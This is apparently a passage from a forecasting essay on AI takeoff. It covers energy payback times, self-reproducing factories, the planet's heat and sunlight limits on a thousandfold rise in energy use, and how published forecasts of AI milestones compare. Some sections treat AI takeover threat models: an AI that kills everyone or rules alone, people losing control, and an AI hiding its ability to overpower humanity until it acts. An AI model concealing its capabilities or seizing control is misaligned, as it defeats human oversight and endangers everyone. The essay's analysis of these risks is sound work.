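The authors replied that these bottlenecks are real but not tight enough to prevent the growth they describe. They also argued that if AI companies are close to automating their own research, they are probably close to having capable robots. Binder's calculations support the first claim, if robots can do all the work. The second argument is weaker, because AI could become excellent at research while robots still made too many mistakes to work unsupervised. If robots took ten years longer to become reliable than the authors expect, the buildout would start about ten years later, even if output then doubled every year.

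## Why a thousandfold rise in energy use would come late

A thousandfold rise in energy use takes ten doublings, which would last ten months at one a month or ten years at one a year. Binder and Forethought both estimate that an automated industry would at first double about once a year. That growth could begin only after robots had learned to do nearly all physical work. Kokotajlo seemed to allow just four years between AI that could do remote work and the thousandfold rise, so he must have had much faster growth in mind.

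### Catching up with existing industry

Kokotajlo's example starts with 1000 tonnes of factories that reproduce themselves every month. After a year there would be about 4 million tonnes of them, and after two years about 17 billion. However, the new factories would have to grow as large as existing industry before they doubled the world's energy use, and then double about ten more times to raise it a thousandfold.

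How long a thousandfold rise in energy use would take depends on how much equipment would match today's industry. One way to estimate that amount is from the power supply alone. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder designs a very light solar power system and lists nine elements that might run short. To supply the 18 terawatts (trillion watts) the world uses today, the system would need about 590 million tonnes of these elements, mostly iron. Factories that started at 1000 tonnes and doubled every month would reach that weight in 19 months and a thousand times that weight in 29.

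This is optimistic, because the list leaves out aluminium, and the factories that use the power weigh something too. But a tenfold error in the weight changes the answer by only a little over three months. Even if the new factories had to match a trillion tonnes, which is roughly the weight of everything people have built, including roads and houses, they would catch up in 30 months and reach the thousandfold rise in 40. The whole process would therefore take about 30 to 40 doublings:

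| Doubling time | Starting from industry as large as today's | Starting from 1000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 7 to 9 months |
| 1 month | 10 months | 2.5 to 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 to 20 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 to 40 years |

With monthly doubling, Kokotajlo's four-year gap is possible but tight. It leaves between 8 and 18 months for AI to invent the factories and for somebody to build the first 1000 tonnes. If the doubling time were two months, four years would not be enough.

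Starting from a small, fast-growing industry is also not always quicker than expanding existing industry. If existing industry could double every year, a new industry starting at 1000 tonnes would reach the thousandfold rise first only if it doubled at least once every three or four months. An AI with a government's help could start with more, and if it converted existing factories and began with a million tonnes, it would need ten fewer doublings.

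Kokotajlo agreed that nothing resembling human industrial society would reach a thousandfold rise in energy use within 20 years. But he was concerned that "a million superintelligences commanding an obedient human nation-state" could design an economy that grew much faster. In that scenario, people hand over a country, or lose control of it, before energy use rises sharply.

### How payback time limits growth

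Even an economy with unlimited labour needs energy to build its energy supply, so its growth depends on energy payback time. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose a country gets all its energy from panels with a payback time of T, and uses all of it to make more panels. Its energy supply can then grow at a rate of at most 1/T. Because the new panels help to make the next ones, the supply can double in about 0.69 × T. If the payback time is one year, the doubling time is a little over eight months. If the country also uses half its energy for something else, the doubling time rises to nearly 17 months.

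Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put the energy payback time of current solar power at about one year, depending on location. Philipps and Warmuth (2025) gave 1.1 years for systems in northern Europe and 0.9 years for those in the south. Binder finds that other current energy sources also take around a year, counting only the electricity they deliver.

He calculates a similar payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment must run to produce enough of its own product to reproduce itself. For steel, this includes the steel in the steelworks and in the machines that other industries use to supply it. Binder assumes that robots do all the work and that factories run around the clock:

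| Industry | Payback time today | Payback time if everything runs on solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing equipment | 10 days | 10 days |

Binder concludes that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, but only slightly tighter than the others while fossil fuels last. The economy he models doubles about every seven months with today's energy sources. Free energy would shorten that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

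Energy is a much more serious constraint if it comes from solar power, because electricity then has to replace oil, gas and coal, and solar panels need a lot of equipment for the energy they produce. The payback time of 1.6 years means the electricity supply cannot double faster than about every 13 months. The economy as a whole doubles about every 17 months, so a thousandfold rise would take more than 14 years.

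Growth would also start below its maximum rate. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, energy output takes 7.7 years to grow eightfold, or 4.9 years if equipment runs around the clock. If energy output then kept doubling at the model's maximum rate, the thousandfold rise would come about 12 to 17 years after machines became able to do all the work. This estimate is probably too early for today's technology, because the model does not include replacing fossil fuels.

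### Power systems that pay back in days

Better technology could greatly shorten the payback time. Manufacturers build solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of the material in them protects them from the weather. If the number of panels doubled every few months, a panel that lasted one year would be good enough.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples, much as farmers cover soil with plastic sheeting. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The two layers that absorb the light are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. About half the energy used to make the panel goes into the plastic around them. Power at night would come from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron.

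For the whole system, including batteries, the payback time depends mostly on how far the electricity has to travel:

| Distance | Payback time with today's materials processing | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1000 km | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3000 km | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

The last column shows what would happen if factories made every material with the least energy that chemistry allows. They are unlikely to get very close to this minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice as much, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio.

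Building the factories takes energy too. Binder's example is a cell for smelting aluminium, which takes 2.6 terajoules to build. It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 terajoules, so in about 16 days production uses as much energy as building the cell did. In an economy that grows slowly, the energy used for construction hardly matters, because the cell lasts for years. If the economy doubles every two weeks, most cells have only just started running, and building them uses a large part of the energy supply.

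The shortest doubling time for the 1000 km system is 16 days, counting factories and the time to build them. It stays below about a month for all of Binder's designs, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit or waiting between steps. At 16 days each, ten doublings would take less than six months.

So energy does not rule out Kokotajlo's monthly doubling, but the design is far from a working product. Nobody makes this kind of panel on a large scale. Engineers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to last a year. Claude Opus 4.7 helped develop the design, and Binder used Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how light the factories could be. He thinks an energy payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy needed to make the system is spread over many components.

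According to Philipps and Warmuth, manufacturers cut the silicon in each watt of solar capacity from 16 grams in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024. An AI might make an equally large improvement in much less than 20 years, but it would still have to test whether thin-film solar cells could survive wind and rain.

The rest of the economy might also be unable to keep up with the energy supply. Binder expects mining and smelting to grow fast enough, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips. If chip factories could double only once a year, an energy supply that doubled every month would soon produce more power than anyone could use.

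### Two centuries of energy use

Richard121, the commenter who expected businesses to take a decade to automate, put the chance of a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. He or she gave these figures for world energy use:

| Year | Energy use (TWh) | Years to roughly double |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 5,653 | |
| 1890 | 10,684 | 90 |
| 1940 | 22,869 | 50 |
| 1960 | 41,814 | 20 |
| 1978 | 85,869 | 18 |
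| 2018 | 172,514 | 40 |

To double ten times in 20 years, energy use would have to double every two years, nine times as fast as it ever has. At the record pace of one doubling in 18 years, ten doublings would take 180 years.

Richard121 also argued that a medium or large power plant takes 5 to 10 years to build even without legal obstacles. AI could build more plants at once, but probably could not build each one much faster. Under the formula Binder uses for construction delays, the number of plants with a payback time of one year could double at most every 2.6 years if each took five years to build, or every four years if each took ten. Ten doublings would then take 26 to 40 years. The formula slightly exaggerates the delay because it assumes that builders use all the energy for a plant on the first day.

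Fuel is also limited. Binder puts fossil fuel reserves at about a trillion tonnes of carbon, and people burn about 10 billion tonnes a year. At a thousand times today's rate, the reserves would last about five weeks, but they would run out before use rose that far. If fossil fuel use doubled every year, the reserves would be gone after about six years, when energy use was roughly 70 times today's.

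Solar power largely avoids these two problems. It needs no fuel, and a solar farm can start producing electricity before it is finished. Binder rejects nuclear plants for rapid growth partly because they take so long to build, which is also Richard121's objection. Solar capacity has also grown much faster than total energy use. Philipps and Warmuth found that it rose by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, which means it doubled about every three years.

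Even if solar output kept doubling every three years, it would grow too slowly for an early thousandfold rise in energy use. Solar panels produced about 1,640 TWh in 2023, just under 1% of the world's energy use. At that rate, their output would take about 20 years to match today's total energy use and about 50 to reach a thousand times that amount.

Greenblatt strongly disagreed with Richard121, arguing that vastly superhuman intelligence could make growth keep accelerating. He thought large-scale fusion or even a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the sun, was quite plausible within five years of AGI if policy or coordination did not restrict growth. Kokotajlo complained that Richard121 had not engaged with the main argument, which was about growth rates. Nesov noted that fruit flies can multiply within days and suggested that an AI that mastered biotechnology might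 build large structures out of small things that grow that quickly.

According to the replies, the past might be a poor guide because people had to build and run the new mines and power stations during every doubling in the table, and the number of people grew slowly. Self-reproducing machines would remove that limit. But Greenblatt's five years depend on technologies that do not exist, and Binder notes that even the fastest-growing algae and bacteria cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

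Erdil had more general doubts about the thousandfold rise. In the dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, he said one could tell a compelling story about why it might happen within 10 or 20 years, and an equally compelling one about why it would not. He found it hard to judge how much either should convince him. He compared this to a betting rule that tells people to stake less than their own calculations recommend, because the calculations have a good chance of being wrong.

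His caution makes particular sense for energy because a thousandfold rise depends on many conditions. Suppose it needs capable robots, a doubling time of about a month, no long interruption and an owner who wants that much growth. If each has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 24%. This is still hundreds of times higher than Richard121's estimate. The historical record suggests that a thousandfold rise is very unlikely while people do most of the building, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

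### Sunlight and heat

Ten doublings would also bring industry close to the planet's limits. The world uses about 180,000 TWh a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. A thousand times that is 20,000 terawatts, or about 12% of the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth intercepts.

Collecting 12% of the sunlight would require covering far more than 12% of the Earth's surface, because clouds and air block some of the light, panels convert only part of the rest, and dust and heat cause further losses. Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average, day and night. Covering all the land on Earth with them would produce about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 300 times today's energy use. For a thousandfold rise, they would have to cover the oceans too. Panels twice as efficient would need to cover only half of the Earth's surface.

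Materials would run short before land did. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would be enough for only about 100 terawatts of Binder's panels, although seawater contains far more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium. By his figures, known copper resources would be enough for about 1,700 terawatts, with panels on less than a third of the land, although he writes that copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of it. To use aluminium instead of copper, engineers would have to redesign the system.

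Heat is a further limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace or a computer. If people used a thousand times as much energy as today, and it came from fusion or another source that adds new heat to the planet, it would release about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

The Earth would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. That heat would equal about 17% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which is about 240 watts per square metre. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 4%, or about 10 °C. The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

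Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. Forty watts, ten times as much, would cause about 30 °C of warming if the same relationship held. It probably would not hold so far outside the range scientists have studied, but either figure would be a catastrophe for people.

Smaller rises are much less demanding:

| Rise in energy use | Doublings | New heat per square metre | Rough warming if all the heat is new | Land under Binder's panels |
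|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.4 watts | 0.3 °C | 3% |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 watts | 3 °C | A third |
| 1000 times | 10 | 40 watts | 10 to 30 °C | More than all of it |

A tenfold rise would transform the economy but would still fit on Earth without much trouble. A hundredfold rise would compete with farms and forests for land, or warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would. If energy use doubled every year, a tenfold rise would take a little over three years and a hundredfold rise less than seven. The thousandfold rise chosen in the dialogue would require more than six doublings after the tenfold rise, including the most difficult ones.

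Solar power usually warms the planet less than fusion does, because most of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have heated the ground anyway. The panel adds heat to the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Over dark ocean water, it adds hardly any. In a bright desert, if the sand reflects 35% of the light and the panel only 10%, the panel adds about 50 watts of heat per square metre, slightly more than the 40 watts of electricity it produces. Pale panels or mirrors elsewhere could offset this, but they would take up even more space.

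Industry could avoid heating the Earth by moving into space, where sunlight is stronger and constant. About 60 million square kilometres of panels near Earth's distance from the sun would produce 20,000 terawatts at the efficiency that Binder assumes. If they were as light as his film, they would weigh about 6 billion tonnes. Launching all of that from Earth would be extremely difficult, so an AI would probably have to mine the Moon or asteroids and build up a second industry there from a small start. It would also have to use the power in space, because any power beamed down would end up as heat on Earth.

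People who were still in control would have strong reasons to stop energy use from growing long before it had risen a thousandfold on Earth. An AI that did not need people could let the planet get much hotter, although its machines would then be harder to cool. If energy use on Earth rose a thousandfold, nobody would be protecting the climate people depend on.

### Energy use as a warning

World energy use would give little sign of the earlier stages. In 2024, data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh of electricity by the International Energy Agency's estimate, which is about 0.2% of the energy the world uses. AI accounted for only part of this. If data centres' electricity use quadrupled, the world's total energy use would rise by less than 1%. Even if data centres used a thousand times as much electricity as in 2024, total energy use would only slightly more than triple.

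An intelligence explosion in software could therefore happen without any visible change in world energy use. Local electricity figures would be more useful, though they cannot show whether an AI is obedient. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide from its electricity supplier, and regional grid operators would notice the demand long before it affected the world total.

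Self-reproducing factories would also be hard to notice in total energy use. If 1000 tonnes of Kokotajlo's factories doubled every month and used as much energy per tonne as Binder's solar power system could supply, they would use less than 1% of the world's energy after a year. Seven months later they would use as much as the rest of the world. Governments publish annual energy statistics months after the year ends, so the first figures to show something extraordinary might appear when the new industry was already larger than the old one. Satellite pictures of the factories would be a much better warning.

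Energy use might also never rise a thousandfold, even after a takeover. Binder's main reason to expect growth is competition between countries, and an AI that ruled alone would have no competitor. It might still want more energy for its own projects or for protection against distant threats, or it might have a goal that needs little energy, such as keeping its position secure for as long as possible. People who kept control of AI could also decide that ten times today's energy was enough. The person who posted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had established very little about its likelihood.

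Energy use could fall at first. Most of it now goes to heating homes, moving people and goods, and making things that people buy. If an AI killed everyone, nearly all of that demand would disappear within days. The AI's remaining data centres and factories might use only a few per cent of today's energy. If they used 1%, energy use would have to double almost seven times to return to today's level.

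## What published forecasts say about the gaps

Few people have forecast when energy use might rise a thousandfold, but many have published dates for earlier milestones, usually one at a time. Subtracting one date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between two milestones, even when both dates come from the same forecaster.

### Why subtracting dates does not work

Suppose AI is equally likely to take over AI research in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 or 2036. Whichever year it is, there is a 60% chance that AI becomes able to do all work one year later, and a 40% chance that this takes ten years. The second milestone then has ten possible dates:

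| AI takes over research | AI can do all work, after one year (12% each) | AI can do all work, after ten years (8% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2038 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2042 |
| 2034 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 2036 | 2037 | 2046 |

The median date for research is 2032. The chance that AI can do all work is 48% by 2035 and 60% by 2037, so the median date for all work is 2037. The median dates are five years apart, but the median gap is one year, and the gap is never five years. Averages can be subtracted safely. Here the average dates are 2032 and 2036.6, and the average gap is 4.6 years.

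If the odds were reversed, with a 60% chance of the ten-year gap, the medians would be 2032 and 2038, only six years apart, although the median gap would be ten years. Medians five or six years apart are therefore compatible with a typical gap of either one year or ten.

The gap may also depend on the starting date. If a start by 2032 always led to the one-year gap and a later start to the ten-year gap, the median dates would be 2032 for the start and 2033 for the end. The one-year gap would still have a 60% chance.

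Separate forecasts of when two events will happen don't settle which comes first. If the dates in the table were independent, there would be a 24% chance that AI became able to do all work before it took over research. The definitions rule out that order, because "all work" includes AI research. But they allow either order for overpowering capability and the automation of physical work.

### Greenblatt's one-year gap

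Greenblatt's forecasts show the same effect. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expected AI to take over AI research completely in about 2030 or 2031, and to do every job better than any human in about 2033. But he said that if he saw the first happen, he would expect the second "probably within a year".

Greenblatt had explained the discrepancy a few months earlier, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.75 years. One reason is that each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these long delays add up. The other is that the 1.75 years assumes parity comes before 2035, which shortens the gap because Greenblatt thinks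 an early start and fast progress tend to go together.

The gap in the interview is shorter partly because it starts later, at full automation instead of parity.

Greenblatt forecasts a one-year gap because he expects that, once AI matches the best human researchers, the next year will bring as much progress as four or five years do now. Patel had been sceptical because he thought the supply of computing power and data from human experts would limit progress, but he ended up thinking Greenblatt had made a pretty good case.

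Greenblatt's tests show how unevenly AI abilities can develop. With some guidance from him, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, where they could easily check their results. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. This kind of judgement has been improving more slowly than other skills. Greenblatt's gap starts only when AI matches the best researchers, who need good judgement too. If AI could take over research without it, many other jobs might remain out of reach for years.

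### The forecasts compared

The most recent forecasts here come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, gave their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" and for "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. The table sets them beside forecasts by Greenblatt and Cotra, the 2023 dialogue and a survey by AI Impacts:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date or chance |
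|---|---|---|
| Habryka and colleagues, November 2023 | AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely | Kokotajlo 2027, Cotra 2036, Erdil 2063 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI research: losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people | Early 2030 |
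| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI production, from mines and power stations to chips | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Parity in AI research: the leading company would rather fire its researchers and programmers than go back to the AI of 2020 | Early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2034 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Parity in both AI production and winning wars | Late 2034 |
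| Greenblatt, mid-2026 | AI takes over AI research completely | 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt, mid-2026 | AI beats all humans on the job | About 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI: AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

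The forecasters also assume different things about policy. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Greenblatt's early 2026 forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out drastic measures against AI.

The 2023 dialogue covers remote work and energy use, but not when AI could overpower humanity or do physical work. The disagreement about remote work was partly about how far to trust the models Cotra and Kokotajlo used, which forecast AI from growth in computing power. Erdil said that if he fully accepted these models, he would roughly agree with Cotra's 13 years. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and judge that such a model had captured most of what mattered. If it turned out to be wrong in an important way, he saw no other clear route to AI that could do remote work and expected it to take much longer.

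Cotra's median for AI research is about two and a half years earlier than her median for AI production. In Planned Obsolescence, she also writes that she expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She gives no date for when AI could first take over.

Greenblatt's medians for top-expert AI and for production and war are only a few months apart, but this doesn't mean he expects a gap of a few months or is confident about the order. AI could reach parity in industry and war while people are still better at some cognitive tasks.

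The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues limit how long the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI is likely to be. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance that TED-AI does. A TED-AI would almost certainly also count as a superhuman AI researcher, so if the researcher arrives by then, the chance that TED-AI does too is 50/80, or about 63%. If both arrive by then, the gap would be little more than a year at most, and probably only months, because the forecast dates from November 2026. The 80% is invented, but any lower figure would make a short gap more likely.

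### Tasks and occupations

The two dates from AI Impacts are 69 years apart, although they seem to be for nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the work of every occupation.

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed about 2,800 AI researchers, asking some when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. Researchers gave a 10% chance of the first by 2027 and of the second by 2037. The median dates were much further apart, at 69 years. That gap was down from 104 years in the 2022 survey, when the medians were 2060 and 2164.

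The survey did not establish what caused the difference. If both questions describe the same event, the difference must come from how they were asked. Before answering, people asked about occupations gave dates for several particular jobs and thought of one that would be among the last to become automatable. This may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. An occupation might also involve more than the tasks people think of when they picture it, such as taking responsibility for mistakes.

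Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption should not explain the difference. Some researchers may still have pictured real workplaces when they thought about occupations.

A forecast about jobs may not be comparable with one about tasks. The forecasts in the 2023 dialogue were about replacing 99% of remote jobs, whereas Lifland and colleagues define TED-AI mainly by tasks. The surveys also give no reason to expect a 69-year gap between AI that can do every task and AI that can do every job, because no single researcher forecast that gap.

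### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later after 2023 and then earlier again in 2026. In 2023, his median for the automation of remote work was 2027. By the start of 2026, he did not expect even the Automated Coder, which would replace only software engineers, until late 2029. In April, he moved this date to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed in either forecast.

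Cotra also appears to expect automation sooner than she did. In 2023 her median date for automating 99% of remote jobs was 2036. Her median for parity in AI production is now mid-2032, even though that production includes a great deal of physical work. Parity is easier to reach than replacing 99% of workers, so the two dates do not show exactly how much her forecast has changed.

If AI progress is slower than a scenario assumes, the gap between milestones starts later and lasts longer. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

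In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also revised the model of the gap itself. The model had previously left out the time needed to train new models with improved algorithms, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland then forecast somewhat faster takeoffs than the model produced, in Lifland's case mainly because it leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy.

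Brendan Halstead capped the gap from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at two years in a quarter of his simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another, and left the rest uncapped. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap, in case the model had missed steps in AI research. These adjustments reflect his judgement of the gap's length and don't affect when it starts.

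The biggest change came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as these estimates implied. Lifland moved his median forecast for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

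This is much more direct evidence of acceleration than staff surveys, but it covers one company and has wide uncertainty. It also does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. That analysis would help outsiders judge how long a takeoff might last.

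Most of the methods behind the November forecast estimate when the superhuman researcher arrives. One extends the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments and gives a date in the second half of 2027. Another extrapolates from staff reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. Neither models how much progress would speed up as AI did more of the research. The group's main model does, so it can help estimate the gap to TED-AI, but METR had just reported a finding that this model did not predict.

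Other forecasters disagree about how much the evidence should change their dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He used OpenAI data in which the length of internal tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted. If he is right, AI will take over research later than Lifland and colleagues expect, but the gap after that could still be long or short.

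The recent record favours forecasts of earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results cover how fast AI improved and don't test any forecast of the time between automating research and automating other work.

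### Overpowering capability and energy use

None of the forecasts in the table gives a separate date for when AI could overpower humanity. Greenblatt's milestone for production and war comes closest, because it includes strategy, logistics and cyberattacks. But it also requires AI to be able to run factories without people, an ability Kokotajlo thinks a takeover wouldn't require. Its date therefore doesn't show whether AI could win a war before it could run factories on its own.

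Some recent warnings concern takeover. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. A takeover in 2027 would come before the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted in 2018, so it would fit the views of Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky better than his own earlier view.

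Neither warning includes a probability, and readers disagreed about what Lifland's meant. One asked whether losing control meant that AI would prevent people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use the phrase to mean human extinction and others to mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment. Extinction and gradual disempowerment could happen years apart.

The 2023 dialogue remains the main source of dated forecasts for energy use. Kokotajlo's apparent four-year gap would put the thousandfold rise at around 2031. Binder's forecast of 12 to 17 years from machines that can do all the work to the thousandfold rise gives the length of a gap but no date, as does Davidson's median of about three years for takeoff.

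Adding such a gap to someone else's median date would also be a mistake. Adding Binder's 12 to 17 years to Cotra's mid-2032, for example, would give 2044 to 2049. But Cotra's date is for parity in production, which comes before AI can do all the work, so the count would start too early. If the starting date could also be very late and the gap very long, the median for the thousandfold rise would probably be later than the sum of the two.

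Forecasters could ask about gaps directly, for example by asking whether robots will be able to do 99% of physical work by 2031 if AI takes over AI research in 2028. Prediction markets seldom include conditional questions like this, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition is not met. AI forecasters can answer them cheaply and now match the best humans on ordinary questions. But in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

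Another problem with asking forecasters about AI's ability to overpower humanity is that nobody would know how to settle the question. Researchers can test whether a robot can repair a boiler, but an AI that could defeat humanity might never try to, or might hide the ability until it does.
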